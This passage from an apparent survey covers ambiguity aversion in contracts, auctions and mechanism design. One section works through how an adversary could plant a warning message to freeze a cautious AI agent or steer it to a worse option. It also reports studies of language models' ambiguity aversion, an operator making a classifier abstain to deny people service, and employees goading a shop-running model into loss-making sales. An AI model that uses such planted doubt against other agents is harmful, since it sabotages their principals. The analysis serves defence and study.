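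Suppose ε is 0.1 and the third party wants to leave the buyer at most 1 dollar. By Bose and Mutuswami's formula, the first price is 99 dollars, the next is about 10 cents lower, and the steps shrink from there. A buyer who values the object at 80 dollars accepts at just over 79. The price reaches 5 dollars after about 3,000 steps. Almost every worthwhile trade now happens, so the surplus rises to about 16.6 dollars.

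The buyer gets less than 0.5, whereas in the best clear mechanism he could expect about 7.0, half of the surplus. Bose and Mutuswami acknowledge that the seller takes almost everything, and that their method would not suit a designer who also wanted to divide the gains fairly. The method also relies on the buyer reconsidering his plan at every price. In a mechanism with a single round, a small amount of ambiguity brings only a small improvement.

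Luciano de Castro and Nicholas Yannelis (2018) reach full efficiency without such a sequence of offers. In a 2012 draft, as described by Bose and Mutuswami, each trader judges every action by that action's worst case and thinks the other trader's value could be anything. De Castro and Yannelis show that trade can then be efficient with truthful reporting, willing participation and no outside money.

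An example that is not from their paper shows why the traders have no reason to lie. They report their values, trade if the buyer's report is higher, and set the price halfway between the two reports. A buyer with value 80 who reports 50 gets a better price if they trade, but in his worst case the seller's value is 60, they do not trade, and he gets nothing. He would also get nothing in the worst case if he were honest. If he reports 90, the seller's value might be 89, and he would pay 89.50 for something worth 80 to him. No lie improves his worst case, and the same reasoning applies to the seller.

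Here the buyer and the seller both gain. Each gets about 8.3 on average, compared with 7.0 under the best unambiguous mechanism when both are Bayesian. The same kind of pessimism let a seller take the full surplus by hiding her pricing rule, but under this rule the traders keep the gains.

This works only if the pessimism is extreme. Suppose the buyer values the good at 80 and is certain that there is at least a 10% chance that the seller's value is exactly 40. If he reports 80, he pays 60 in that case and gains 20, so his worst-case expected gain is 2. If he reports 50, he pays 45 and gains 35, so his worst-case expected gain is 3.5. He therefore lies, and some good trades fail again.

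## Can an adversary freeze or steer a cautious AI agent by creating ambiguity?

Some AI researchers have designed agents that judge each option by its worst case, and some language models prefer known odds to unknown ones even though nobody designed them to. An adversary might exploit either kind of system by giving it reasons for doubt, but for now this is mostly an inference from the theory. Nobody seems to have tested an ambiguous contract, selling rule or message on an AI agent, and the closest experiments manipulate AI systems in other ways.

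### Agents that are cautious by design

A reinforcement learning agent tries out actions and learns which ones bring the most reward. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior over the environments it might be in, and its strongest guarantees hold only if the prior includes the true environment. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, argue that an agent in the open world cannot meet this condition, because the world contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complex. No workable set of models includes an exact description of such a world, so a Bayesian agent can become confident in a false model.

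Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 to deal with this problem. An infra-Bayesian agent averages over its hypotheses, as a Bayesian would, when it has grounds for weighting them. Otherwise it keeps them all and follows the maxmin rule. Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working version, for simple problems in which the agent faces the same choice repeatedly. Kosoy has since extended the theory to other learning problems, and *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) cites that work.

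An infra-Bayesian agent does not update prior by prior. It values a payoff f under each hypothesis at

λE_μ[f] + b

where μ is a probability distribution, λ is its weight and b is a running total. When news rules out some cases, the agent adds to b what its plan would have earned in those cases, multiplied by their probability. The 90-ball urn shows the effect. The agent planned to choose bet B whatever the colour, and it now sees a green ball.

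| Bet after green | If θ balls are green | If θ balls are red | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2/3 × 3 + 0 = 2 | 1/3 × 0 + 2 = 2 | 2 |
| A | 2/3 × 2 + 0 = 4/3 | 1/3 × 1 + 2 = 7/3 | 4/3 |

The second term in each sum is b, the amount that bet B would have earned on the red balls. With b included, the agent still prefers B, whereas an agent that updated prior by prior would switch to A. Coloured lights and other schemes that rely on the agent changing its plan should therefore fail against an agent that includes b.

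The simplest ambiguous contracts should also fail against Aryal and colleagues' agent. It can compare policies that choose at random, and it draws its action from the one it picks, so it could escape the contract for the mixed job by tossing a coin, as a worker could. Nobody has offered it such a contract, so this prediction rests only on how the agent works.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define a different cautious agent, which is Bayesian. It ranks its models of the world by their current probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds a fixed threshold β. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case reward across those models. It lets a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe, choose instead if every policy's worst case is zero reward, or if a random draw from its beliefs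 suggests that the mentor would do much better.

Cohen and Hutter prove that as β approaches 1, the agent becomes almost certain never to cause an event of a given kind that has not happened before, even if its designers could not have described that event. The proof uses an imagined world that matches the real one until the event happens and gives no reward afterwards. Until the event happens, no observation can favour the real world over the imagined one. With a high enough β, the imagined world stays in the agent's set and the agent avoids the event. The guarantee thus depends on the agent taking seriously a threat it cannot rule out, and an adversary who could introduce such a threat would be using the same caution.

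In robust reinforcement learning, an older approach, the agent maximises its worst-case reward over a set of possible rules for how the environment responds to its actions. If engineers fix that set in advance, no message can widen it. An adversary can manipulate the set only if the system estimates it from data he can influence.

### Language models and unknown odds

Nobody gives a language model a set of priors, so researchers infer its attitude to ambiguity from its answers, as they do with people. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a bet with a known 50% chance of winning and a bet with unknown odds. They matched the two bets in expected value, varied the prize and recorded how often the model chose the known odds. They report near-complete ambiguity aversion in models that reason before they answer. In two of the experiments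 described earlier, between 32% and 54% of the human participants were ambiguity-averse.

Tak and colleagues closely examined the small open model Qwen3-4B. When given the odds, it nearly always took the option with the higher expected value, and it showed little loss aversion. It therefore resembles the worker in the contract models, who does not mind risk but dislikes unknown odds.

However, this test does not show how strong the aversion is. When two bets have the same expected value, even a slight dislike of unknown odds will make a model choose the known ones every time. The ambiguous contracts work only if the aversion is stronger. A model that thought the two versions equally likely would have to give up an expected 2 to choose the mixed job over the left job. In the two-district example, it would have to give up 1/8 to work both districts instead of one. To find out whether a model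 would give up that much, researchers would have to keep improving the unknown bet until the model took it.

The aversion also depends on how researchers intervene on the model. Tak and colleagues found that Qwen3 became somewhat more ambiguity averse when prompted to act sad, but less averse, especially at high stakes, when they altered its internal activations to represent sadness. Models that answered without reasoning often violated basic requirements of rational choice. Such models may be exploitable for other reasons, but the theory of maxmin agents does not describe them well.

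Qwen3 also showed a reversed endowment effect. People usually ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it, but this model tended to do the opposite. A seller who relied on attachment to a default might therefore do worse with it than with people.

Other studies are less relevant to the question. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested older models from four companies on classic questions about preferences and beliefs. Claude 3 Opus gave human-like answers to four of the six questions about preferences, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the older Claude 2 to one. These counts combine several kinds of preference, so they do not show how each model treats unknown odds. Telling a model to think as a rational investor who maximises expected utility made its answers only modestly more rational.

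Helzner's *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet choices between Ellsberg-style urns, but warned that this was not a test of ambiguity aversion. The study measures how closely choices follow expected utility, using a statistical model that assumes the chooser has a single prior. An LLM that avoided ambiguity would not fit that assumption, and the method could not identify the reason for the misfit. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) replaced some numerical probabilities with verbal expressions of likelihood and found that LLMs' choices were unstable.

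Tests with known odds cannot fill the gap, because a model's attitude to risk may be a poor guide to its attitude to ambiguity. Qwen3 was close to neutral towards risk but strongly averse to ambiguity. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared 20 models and found that reasoning models tended to make rational choices and ignored the order and framing of the options, while conversational models were less rational and reacted to both. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) found GPT-4o and o1-mini more risk averse than human respondents. *Measuring risk preferences in large language models using adaptive binary search* (Cohen, Littor and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier results on models' risk preferences as mixed.

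### A planted message that stops the agent

Suppose an agent can do a task that gains 10, or loses 100 with probability p. Doing nothing is worth 0. The expected payoff of the task is

10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p

which is positive as long as p is below 1/11, or about 9.1%.

A maxmin agent thinks the probability p that a task fails is between 0.01 and 0.02. Its worst-case expected payoff is 7.8, so it does the task. A competitor who wants the agent to stop plants a message where the agent will read it, claiming that the task fails 12% of the time. The agent cannot rule this out and raises its upper bound on p to 0.12.

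| Agent | Before the message | After the message |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | 7.8, acts | −3.2, stops |
| Bayesian, p = 0.015, gives the message 5% weight | 8.35, acts | 7.8, acts |

The Bayesian agent averages the claim into its estimate, which rises from 0.015 to about 0.020. It would stop only if it gave the claim a weight above 72%. The maxmin agent stops because it has accepted 0.12 as possible, however unlikely it finds the claim. Tossing a coin between acting and stopping would not help, because any chance of acting lowers its worst-case payoff.

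If the true probability is 0.015, stopping leaves the agent 8.35 worse off on average than doing the task. If the message is true, stopping leaves it 3.2 better off. An agent that receives many such messages does better by stopping at every warning only if more than 72% of the warnings are true. Its error is therefore to respond the same way to every warning, however reliable it is.

The maxmin rule does not by itself require this. Suppose the agent gives the message some weight between 0 and 5%, and otherwise keeps its old range. Its highest estimate of p is then 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.12 = 0.025, so its worst case is 7.25 and it acts. The adversary succeeds only if the agent adds the unsupported claim to its set at full weight.

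In Cohen and Hutter's agent, β sets the share of probability that the models it considers must cover, so it helps determine which warnings affect the agent's decisions. Suppose the agent has only two models, an ordinary one with probability 95% and one with probability 5% in which the warning is true. With β at 0.9, the first model covers the required share, so the agent ignores the warning. With β at 0.99, it has to include both models, and it judges the task by the second. Raising β therefore makes the agent more pessimistic, which protects it from new disasters but also makes it easier to alarm.

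This agent may ask for help instead of stopping. When its random draws suggest that the mentor would do much better than the agent's worst case, it can let the mentor choose, and the mentor may carry out the task. The adversary then gains less from stopping the agent but takes up the mentor's time. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent asks for help less and less often and eventually does at least as well as its mentor. The proof covers environments that react to everything the agent has done, which could include an adversary, but it assumes that the agent's models include the true environment. It also does not limit how much the agent may lose before it does as well as the mentor.

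The attack also depends on inaction looking safe. If doing nothing gave the agent a payoff of −5, it would carry on after the message, because a worst case of −3.2 is better than a certain −5. When inaction is safe, a Bewley agent would not start the task after the message, but it would not abandon a task already under way, because neither choice is better under every prior.

### Agents that keep to their plans

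An agent that keeps to its plans can also stop, depending on what it foresaw. Suppose p is 0.12 after a genuine warning and 0.015 otherwise. The table gives the agent's average payoff per task under two plans, when warnings are genuine and when they are planted.

| Plan | Genuine warnings on 1 task in 10 | Planted warnings on 1 task in 10 | Planted warnings on every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act whatever arrives | 7.2 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
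| Stop when warned | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 |

If the agent considers only the first two cases possible, its best plan is to stop when warned, because its worst-case payoff is then 7.5 rather than 7.2. An occasional planted warning therefore stops it without changing its plan. If it considers only the first and third cases possible, its best fixed plan is to act whether or not it is warned, because a flood of planted warnings would otherwise stop it every time. If it can randomize, it does slightly better by acting with about 87% probability when warned.

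An agent that updates prior by prior stops in both situations. Once a warning arrives, it considers p = 0.12 possible and ignores how badly a habit of stopping would do under a flood. An infra-Bayesian agent would take this into account, because its running total b records the value of its plan in the cases that did not happen. But if it had never considered a flood, keeping to its plan would not help.

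### What an unfounded fear costs

Aryal and colleagues measured how much reward an agent loses by guarding against a danger it cannot rule out. The agent chose repeatedly between two options without knowing which was better. One gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, and the other gave the same reward with probability 0.3. If the world was risky, the better option also occasionally lost the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent guarded against this possibility without assigning it a probability.

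They reported regret, the shortfall compared with an agent that knew the true world. The table gives median regret over a run.

| True worlds | Infra-Bayesian agent | Bayesian agent | Bayesian agent's probability of a risky world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% safe | 39.6 | 0.4 | 1%, correct |
| 99% risky | 9.6 | 9.6 | 99%, correct |
| 99% risky | 9.6 | 609.6 | 1%, wrong |

In the safe worlds, each choice of the poorer option adds 0.4 to the regret on average, so a regret of 39.6 amounts to 99 such choices. The possibility of a trap kept the agent away from the better option for almost the whole run. In the last row, the Bayesian agent suffered a catastrophe in 65% of runs, and the infra-Bayesian agent in 4%.

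The researchers, not an adversary, built in the agent's fear of a trap. The first row still suggests roughly how much an agent could lose in a safe world if an adversary made it treat a trap as possible. The loss also tends to persist, because an agent that avoids an option collects no evidence that the option is safe.

### Steering the agent to a worse option

An adversary may prefer to keep the agent working and steer its choice. Suppose the agent has a second task that gains 6, with the same possible loss of 100 and the same range for p. The second task's worst case is 3.9 and the first's is 7.8, so the agent does the first.

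The supplier of the second task now plants a message claiming that the first task fails up to 7% of the time. That task's worst case falls to 2.3, so the agent switches to the second. If p is really 0.015 for both tasks, the agent earns 4.4 instead of 8.35. A Bayesian agent that gave the message 5% weight would value the first task at about 8.05 and keep doing it. It would switch only if that weight exceeded 65%.

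The adversary can steer the agent with a smaller lie than he needs to stop it. To stop the agent when it had only one task, he had to make it consider a failure rate above 9.1%. To make it switch tasks, he needs only 5.6%, because the first task then looks worse than the second, though still better than doing nothing. But his message has to raise doubts about the first task alone. If the agent raised its upper bound on the failure rate to 7% for both tasks, their worst-case values would be 2.3 and −1.4, and it would stay with the first.

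A planted message works the same way as an ambiguous contract but can be cruder. The adversary only needs the agent to think the claim is possible, and does not have to keep a promise or satisfy the equal-payoff condition.

Another of Aryal and colleagues' experiments suggests that this kind of steering could last. An infra-Bayesian agent chose between two options, knowing only that the first gave a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, that the second did so with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and that the probabilities could change at every step. It always chose the second because its lowest probability was higher. By design, it would not switch even if the first option kept giving rewards more often, because an adversary might be making that option look attractive. If someone convinced the agent that the second option's probability could be as low as 0.2, it would switch to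 the first, and because it doesn't learn from rewards, later good results from the second would not bring it back.

### What experiments with real systems have shown

Researchers have made models avoid risky choices, but the odds were known. When Tak and colleagues prompted Qwen3 to act with even mild fear, it turned down every bet with a possible loss, however large the gain. It behaved like an agent frozen by ambiguity, but it refused because it inferred from the prompt that it was supposed to show fear, not because it had become less sure of the odds. Changing its internal activations to resemble fear had a smaller effect, and the model still responded to expected payoffs.

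*Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, when researchers raised the overall risk and limited the models' resources, some models cut back broadly, some backed down only selectively and others hardly changed. An adversary would therefore have to know which model he was facing.

The clearest demonstration of artificial doubt comes from classifiers, models that sort cases into categories. Many abstain when their confidence is low, so that a person or a stricter procedure can take over. In *Confidential Guardian*, Rabanser and colleagues (2025) showed that a dishonest institution can abuse this safeguard. According to *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), the institution deliberately lowers its model's confidence for the people it wants to disadvantage, and can then deny them a service and blame uncertainty.

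In this study, the adversary is the system's operator and the victims are its customers. The operator changes the model itself, whereas the competitor in the planted-message example could only write something for the agent to read. The study therefore shows that an operator can deliberately make a cautious system uncertain and profit when it abstains, but not that an outsider can do so through text alone.

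The planted message works by changing an agent's beliefs, but outsiders can sometimes steer a language model through its inputs without changing its beliefs. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) had models choose between a safe and a risky asset after being shown images that had no bearing on the payoffs. Images with a positive mood raised the share of risky choices by 16.8 percentage points, while the models' stated probabilities hardly changed and stayed close to the correct Bayesian ones.

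In the best-known case from a real shop, the agent was not cautious enough. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the company, working with the evaluation firm Andon Labs, had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic later reported that the shopkeeper lost money over time and that employees had goaded it into selling products, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. A maxmin shopkeeper would have refused any sale that was sure to lose money, but employees did not need vague terms to get a bargain from this one.

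Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is closer to the setting of the economic models. It simulates a market in which AI agents search, make enquiries, negotiate and pay, and was built partly to study how vulnerable such agents are to manipulation and bias. It is open source, so researchers could use it to run the missing test. They could give AI buyers the best clear offer in one market and a pair of hidden pricing rules in another, then compare what the sellers earn. They would also need to measure how much each buyer would pay to avoid unknown odds. Otherwise, if the hidden rules earned sellers no more than the clear offer, researchers could not tell whether the buyers were not averse enough, misunderstood the offer or simply assumed the two rules were equally likely.

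### Automated systems that look for ambiguity aversion

An AI system could also be the designer. In *Detecting Ambiguity Aversion in Cyberattack Behavior to Inform Cognitive Defense Strategies*, Carney, Hans and colleagues (2025) want an automated defender to recognise which human hackers dislike unknown odds, so that it can exploit this. A hacker who prefers a familiar, well-documented system to an unfamiliar one is making a choice similar to the one in Ellsberg's experiment.

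One study used records from exercises in which professional-style attackers tried to break into a simulated company network over two eight-hour sessions. A language model turned the attackers' notes and the network logs into a list of actions, and a second model estimated the probability that each action reflected ambiguity aversion. Across 1,583 observations from 29 participants, the estimates averaged 0.21, and 15% were above 0.5. A model of loss aversion gave a higher average, 0.44, but no estimates above 0.5.

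These numbers do not show that the attackers were ambiguity averse. The second model counts a choice as averse when an attacker facing great uncertainty takes a safer option over a more rewarding but less familiar one, but someone who only dislikes risk would do the same. Carney and colleagues describe their model's settings as largely exploratory. They also note that attackers in the exercise had little to lose by trying something unfamiliar, and that a real test would need a defender that acts on the estimates and changes what attackers do.

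## What protects an ambiguity-averse agent?

An agent could escape most of these schemes by adopting a single prior, but he would lose the protection that caution gives him when the prior is wrong. He can instead stay cautious and defend himself by committing to a plan, choosing at random, or refusing unclear terms. In some disputes a court will help him.

### Keeping to the plan

Secret offers, coloured lights and unreadable drug tests all work only if the agent abandons the plan he judged best beforehand. If the physician kept to his plan, then by Cheng's no-gain theorem a maxmin company would do no better with the unreadable test than with the best clear one.

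Making plans also protects an ambiguity-averse agent from money pumps. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, argue that under general conditions people who choose as Ellsberg's subjects did will give up something they could have kept for free and gain nothing in return. Unlike standard arguments of this kind, theirs does not assume that a rational agent expects to choose rationally even after an irrational choice. But a money pump needs a series of choices, and an agent who settles the whole series at the start and carries it out avoids the loss, because a plan to give something away for nothing is worse than a plan to keep it.

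Few people seem to keep to their plans without help. *Dynamic Decision Making under Ambiguity* (2021) sorted experimental subjects who were not neutral towards ambiguity into three types. Most were sophisticated, in that they foresaw their own changes of mind and allowed for them. A few were naive and did not foresee them, and very few were resolute and kept to their plans. Most people would therefore need some outside device to hold them to a plan. For example, a bidder can give a broker a price limit and tell him not to call back, and a physician can write the prescription before he opens the envelope.

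Commitment has a downside when the other side responds to it. In the budget example, the department head would reveal less to a director who was bound to his plan, and the director would lose more on average. The two players who see coloured lights would also both do worse if they ignored them.

A plan is no help against an ambiguous contract or a hidden pricing rule, because no news arrives between the offer and the choice.

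### When every player is consistent

Ellis (2018), in *On Dynamic Consistency in Ambiguous Games*, studies games in which each player knows his own type but not the others'. Ellis assumes that every combination of types is possible and that, before learning their types, the players all judge uncertain prospects in the same way, apart from their tastes. He proves that if the players are also dynamically consistent and ignore what can no longer happen, each treats uncertainty about types as a Bayesian would.

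An example with maxmin players shows why. Two players are each either strong or weak, and everyone knows that player 1 is strong with probability 1/2. Whichever type player 1 is, the probability that player 2 is strong is between 0.4 and 0.6. This set of priors is rectangular for player 1, but not for player 2. The probability that player 1 is strong can be as high as 0.6 whether player 2 is strong or weak, but it reaches 0.6 under a different prior in each case.

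A rectangular set for player 2 must include a prior that combines the two. Under that prior, player 1 is strong with probability 0.6, which contradicts what everyone knew. Adding it means the set is no longer rectangular for player 1, and fixing that makes the set non-rectangular for player 2 again. The process can end only when no ambiguity about types is left.

Ellis concludes that nearly all models of auctions and of mechanisms with several ambiguity-averse agents, including those of Lo, Bose and Daripa, and Bose and Renou, must drop one of these properties. If real bidders had all of the properties, the designers in those models would be facing Bayesians. The result also suggests that a bidder who accepts the terms once he knows his own value might have refused them beforehand, so he may do better to decide early whether to take part.

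However, consistency alone does not protect players. Ellis's result does not cover ambiguity about facts other than the players' types, and it depends on the players judging prospects alike. In an early draft of *Dynamic Semi-Consistency*, Bade (2016) showed that the behaviour of consistent players cannot be distinguished from that of Bayesians who may have different priors. A designer can profit from such differences. For example, a seller can profit by insuring bidders against rivals that she considers less likely than they do.

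Hanany, Klibanoff and Mukerji (2020), in *Incomplete Information Games with Ambiguity Averse Players*, reach a similar conclusion using a different approach. They require each player's strategy to be the best one at every point in the game, given the other players' strategies. Even with this requirement, ambiguity aversion enlarges the set of equilibria, and in some of their examples a player uses ambiguity strategically.

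### Beliefs that never need reversing

An agent can also avoid reversals by starting with a rectangular set of priors. Pahlke (2022), in *Dynamic consistency in incomplete information games with multiple priors*, describes how players could form such sets by taking the structure of the game into account. Each player then has his own rectangular set and behaves consistently.

This can leave the agent as pessimistic as the designer wants. It did so with the 90-ball urn, where a player with a rectangular set planned to tell the truth from the start. Bose and Renou point out that a clear mechanism would then be enough, so the designer does not need the lights.

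Hill holds that consistency applies only to the reports an agent expects, and doubts that it conflicts with ambiguity aversion at all. Hill also proves that if an agent plans for exactly the reports a theorist has written down, consistency forces the agent's beliefs into a form like Epstein and Schneider's rectangular sets. An agent with those beliefs would not make Ellsberg's choices, so anyone who does make them must have been planning for different reports.

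An agent could apply this view by asking the designer beforehand for a list of every message she might send, planning his response to each, and treating any other message as if she had sent nothing. This would not protect him from a designer who honestly listed her ambiguous messages unless he also kept to his plan.

### Choosing at random

Howard Raiffa described the best-known way to escape ambiguity in his 1961 reply to Ellsberg. An agent who doesn't know an urn's mix of red and black balls can toss a fair coin to decide which color to bet on. The agent then wins with probability 1/2 whatever the urn contains, so a bet that a maxmin agent valued at 30 dollars becomes worth 50.

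The salesman with two districts can do the same. Under the contract that pays 3/2 for a northern sale in one version and 3/2 for a southern sale in the other, working one district is worth −1/4 to him and working both is worth 0. If he tosses a coin between north and south, he makes a sale half the time, half of them in the district that pays. He earns 3/2 × 1/4 = 3/8 on average and his effort costs 1/4, leaving him 1/8 under either version. To make him work both districts, the client must raise the payment in each version to 2, which costs her 1 on average, the same as the best clear contract.

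Dütting and colleagues prove that this always happens when the worker can randomize. Their proof has four steps.

1. Take an ambiguous contract that induces some job, or some mixture of jobs, at an average cost of T to the client. Let u be what the worker expects to keep after his own costs.
2. Consider every list of payments that would cost T on average if he made the intended choice. Imagine a game in which the worker picks a mixture of jobs and an opponent picks whichever of these lists hurts him most.
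3. The worker can secure u, because the intended choice earns T minus his costs under every such list. He cannot secure more, because the opponent's lists include the client's own versions, and no mixture has a worst case above u against those.
4. By the minimax theorem, the opponent therefore has a single list, possibly not one of the client's versions, that holds the worker to u whatever he does. The intended choice earns u under that list, so the list works as a clear contract at the same cost T.

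A buyer can gain from randomizing too. In the selling example with three values, a buyer who values the object at 3 gets 0.5 if he reports honestly. If he reports 2 with probability 0.8 and 1 with probability 0.2, he gets 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 under rule A and 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8 under rule B.

The seller can respond by lowering the top price from 2.5 to 2.2, which gives this buyer 0.8 for reporting honestly. The other buyers cannot improve their worst cases by randomizing, so she earns 1.4 under either rule. That is less than the 1.5 she earned before but more than the 1.33 from a posted price.

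The proof for contracts does not apply here because it deals with one worker whose costs the client knows. A buyer's value is private, and the single rule that would make a buyer with one value report it truthfully may not work for a buyer with another. The buyer with value 3 behaves like a Bayesian who assigns rule A a probability of 0.6, while the buyer with value 2 behaves like one who is certain of rule A. No single unambiguous rule can match both beliefs, and the seller profits from the difference.

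Randomizing works much better against the longest lists of rules. When values form a continuous range, the seller took the full surplus by refusing exactly one reported number under each rule. A buyer who values the object at 100 can report a random number between 1 and 2. He has zero probability of reporting the refused number, so he gets the object for about 1.50 under every rule.

When one of the agent's options has the same payoff in every case, randomizing between it and another option provides no hedge. Flipping a coin therefore did not help the physician, whose branded drug was always worth 2, and would not help a bidder who can take a sure gain at the current price.

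### Two objections to the coin

The hedge works only if the designer fixes the terms without knowing how the coin fell. If she chose the version of the contract after learning where the salesman had worked, she could always pick the one that pays for the other district, and he would be back at −1/4. This may be hard to do with a contract, because the designer does not see the worker's action. A seller, however, sees the buyer's report. If she chose the rule afterwards, she could refuse a report of 1 and apply rule B to a report of 2, and the buyer's mixture would earn only 0.4. A very pessimistic agent may fear this even when the terms are already sealed. Whether a coin toss in the agent's own head removes ambiguity is still debated (Saito 2015; Ke and Zhang 2020).

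The agent must also follow the result of the coin toss. If the coin picks the north, the salesman again compares working the north alone, worth −1/4, with working both districts, worth 0, and he prefers both, as the client wanted. If he foresees this, the coin is worth nothing to him from the start.

Bade traces the difficulty to two principles that conflict for an ambiguity-averse agent. Dynamic consistency requires him to prefer the north once the coin has chosen it. The other principle is that the coin's result should not change how he ranks the jobs, because the coin has nothing to do with the contract. Bade calls an agent semi-consistent if he keeps to any plan that involves no randomizing but does not change his preferences because of a coin. In the published version, *Dynamic Semi-Consistency* (2022), Bade reports that information is nearly always valuable to such agents.

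Dütting and colleagues note that semi-consistency fits the assumptions behind their main results, so ambiguous contracts still work on a semi-consistent worker. Bade, however, reports in an early draft that adding ambiguous messages to a standard mechanism does not let the designer achieve anything new with semi-consistent agents. The messages help her only if she lets the final outcome itself depend on an ambiguous draw.

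To use the coin, the agent needs a way to commit to the result. The salesman could ask a colleague to toss the coin and book the train ticket.

### Refusing unclear offers

A worker could also turn down any ambiguous contract and wait for a clear one. The table shows the average payoffs in four of the earlier examples, assuming the client then offers the clear contract that is best for her.

| Example | Ambiguous contract: client, worker | Clear contract: client, worker |
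|---|---|---|
| Two districts, sales worth 2 | 1.25, 0 | 1, 0.25 |
| Careful and careless work | 10, 0 | 1, 10 |
| Fire and theft, with r = 200 | 20, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Favoured district, sales worth 9 | 4, 0.2 | 3, 0 |

In the first two rows, the worker gains by refusing the ambiguous contract. He loses nothing even if the client walks away, because that contract would have left him with nothing. In the third row, no clear contract is profitable, so the client drops the venture and a surplus of 20 is lost. In the last row, refusal leaves both sides worse off.

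Refusing every ambiguous contract would also rule out most real ones. Dütting and colleagues find it hard to imagine a contract that leaves no doubt about the consequences of any outcome. If the agent followed this rule, anyone could stop a deal by raising a doubt about a clause. A rival supplier, for example, could win the agent's business just by suggesting that a competitor's terms have a second meaning.

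A narrower rule, which limits the client to an ordered class of contracts, does better. A class is ordered if, of any two contracts in it, one pays at least as much as the other for every outcome. Dütting and colleagues prove that the ordered classes are exactly the ambiguity-proof ones, meaning that the client cannot, in any situation, get the agent to do any job more cheaply with an ambiguous contract from the class than with a clear one.

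A commission of "10% to 15% of sales" is ordered, so the 10% version is the worst one whatever the worker does. The vagueness therefore no longer makes one job look worse than another. The worker can treat the offer as a clear 10% contract, which the client could have offered herself.

A salary plus commission is different if both parts are vague. Suppose one version pays 10 plus a quarter of the sale, and the other pays half of the sale and no salary. For a sale of 20 they pay 15 and 10, and for a sale of 60 they pay 25 and 30, so neither always pays more. Dütting and colleagues show how to use any such pair to build a case in which ambiguity makes a difference. For these numbers, their method gives the following jobs.

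| Job | Cost | Payoff with salary | Payoff without salary | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a sale of 20 | 0 | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Always a sale of 60 | 15 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Either sale, with equal chance | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

No clear contract can induce the last job, because a coin toss between the other two has the same results and costs only 7.5. The ambiguous contract can, if the worker breaks ties in the client's favour. The client would not want the last job here, since always selling 60 creates more surplus. The example therefore shows that crossing contracts can induce jobs that clear contracts cannot, but not that the client always profits from this. If the salary were exact and only the commission rate vague, the versions would be ordered and the client would lose this ability.

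Allowing only pure commissions can cost the client money without helping the worker. In the example with sales of 32, 33 or 34, the best clear contract pays 30 for a sale of 34 and leaves the client 21.4. With a pure commission, her best option is to pay about 5% and accept light work, which leaves her 18.2. The worker gets nothing above his costs in either case, so the restriction lowers total surplus by 3.2.

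### Reading unclear terms against their author

Many legal systems have a rule, *contra proferentem*, that a court should read an unclear term against the party who drafted it. The European Union's Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993 requires traders to write the terms of consumer contracts in plain, intelligible language, and if the meaning of a written term is in doubt, the reading most favourable to the consumer prevails.

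If such a rule were certain to be applied, the client would gain nothing from an ambiguous contract. For each outcome, the worker could claim the highest payment in any version, so the versions would amount to one clear list of payments. The client could have offered that list openly, so she could not earn more than with her best clear contract. In the two-district example, she would owe 3/2 for a sale in either district and keep only 1/2, so she would offer the clear contract that pays 1 instead. The seller with rules A and B would not gain from ambiguity either. Every buyer could claim the sale at a price of 1 available under rule B to anyone who reports 1, so the seller would earn 1, less than the 4/3 from a posted price.

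The rule protects the worker less if he is unsure that a court will apply it. Suppose he thinks it will with probability r and otherwise fears the worse version. If r is 1/2 or less, the client can lower the payment in each version to 1.5/(1 + r), and she still gets both districts worked for 3/4 and keeps the whole surplus. Her gain shrinks only when r is above 1/2. At r = 0.8, each version pays 1 and she keeps 1.1, compared with 1 under a clear contract. Courts in many countries turn to the rule only after other ways of interpreting the contract have failed, so a worker may reasonably doubt that it will be applied.

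The Directive also has an annex listing terms that courts may treat as unfair. It includes terms that a consumer had no real opportunity to read before he was bound, which might cover a hidden pricing rule. It also includes terms that give the trader the exclusive right to interpret the contract, which might cover a clause letting a client settle the meaning of her own fine print. An unfair term does not bind the consumer.

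However, the Directive covers consumers who deal with traders, so it would not help the salesman. Rules about interpreting contracts also don't help when the terms are clear and the agent is unsure about something else, such as his rivals, the meaning of a drug test or a warning from a stranger. The rule would also remove the ambiguous contract in the favoured-district example, from which both sides gained.

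### Which defence stops which attack?

The table shows how the defences perform against the main schemes. The agent is maxmin in every row except the last, where it has Bewley preferences.

| Attack | Keep to the plan | Randomize | Refuse unclear terms | Read terms against the drafter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous contract | No effect | Client gains nothing | Works if a clear offer follows | Works if the court is sure to apply it |
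| Hidden selling rules | No effect | Reduces the gain | Works if a clear offer follows | Works for consumers |
| Secret offers at falling prices | Removes the seller's extra gain | No effect | No effect, as the terms are clear | No effect |
| Unreadable test | A maxmin sender gains nothing | No effect in the drug example | Works if he ignores the test | No effect |
| Planted warning | Works if he planned for false warnings | Little effect | Makes it worse | No effect |
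| Unrequested default | Works if he planned to undo it | No effect | Works if he undoes whatever he did not request | No effect |

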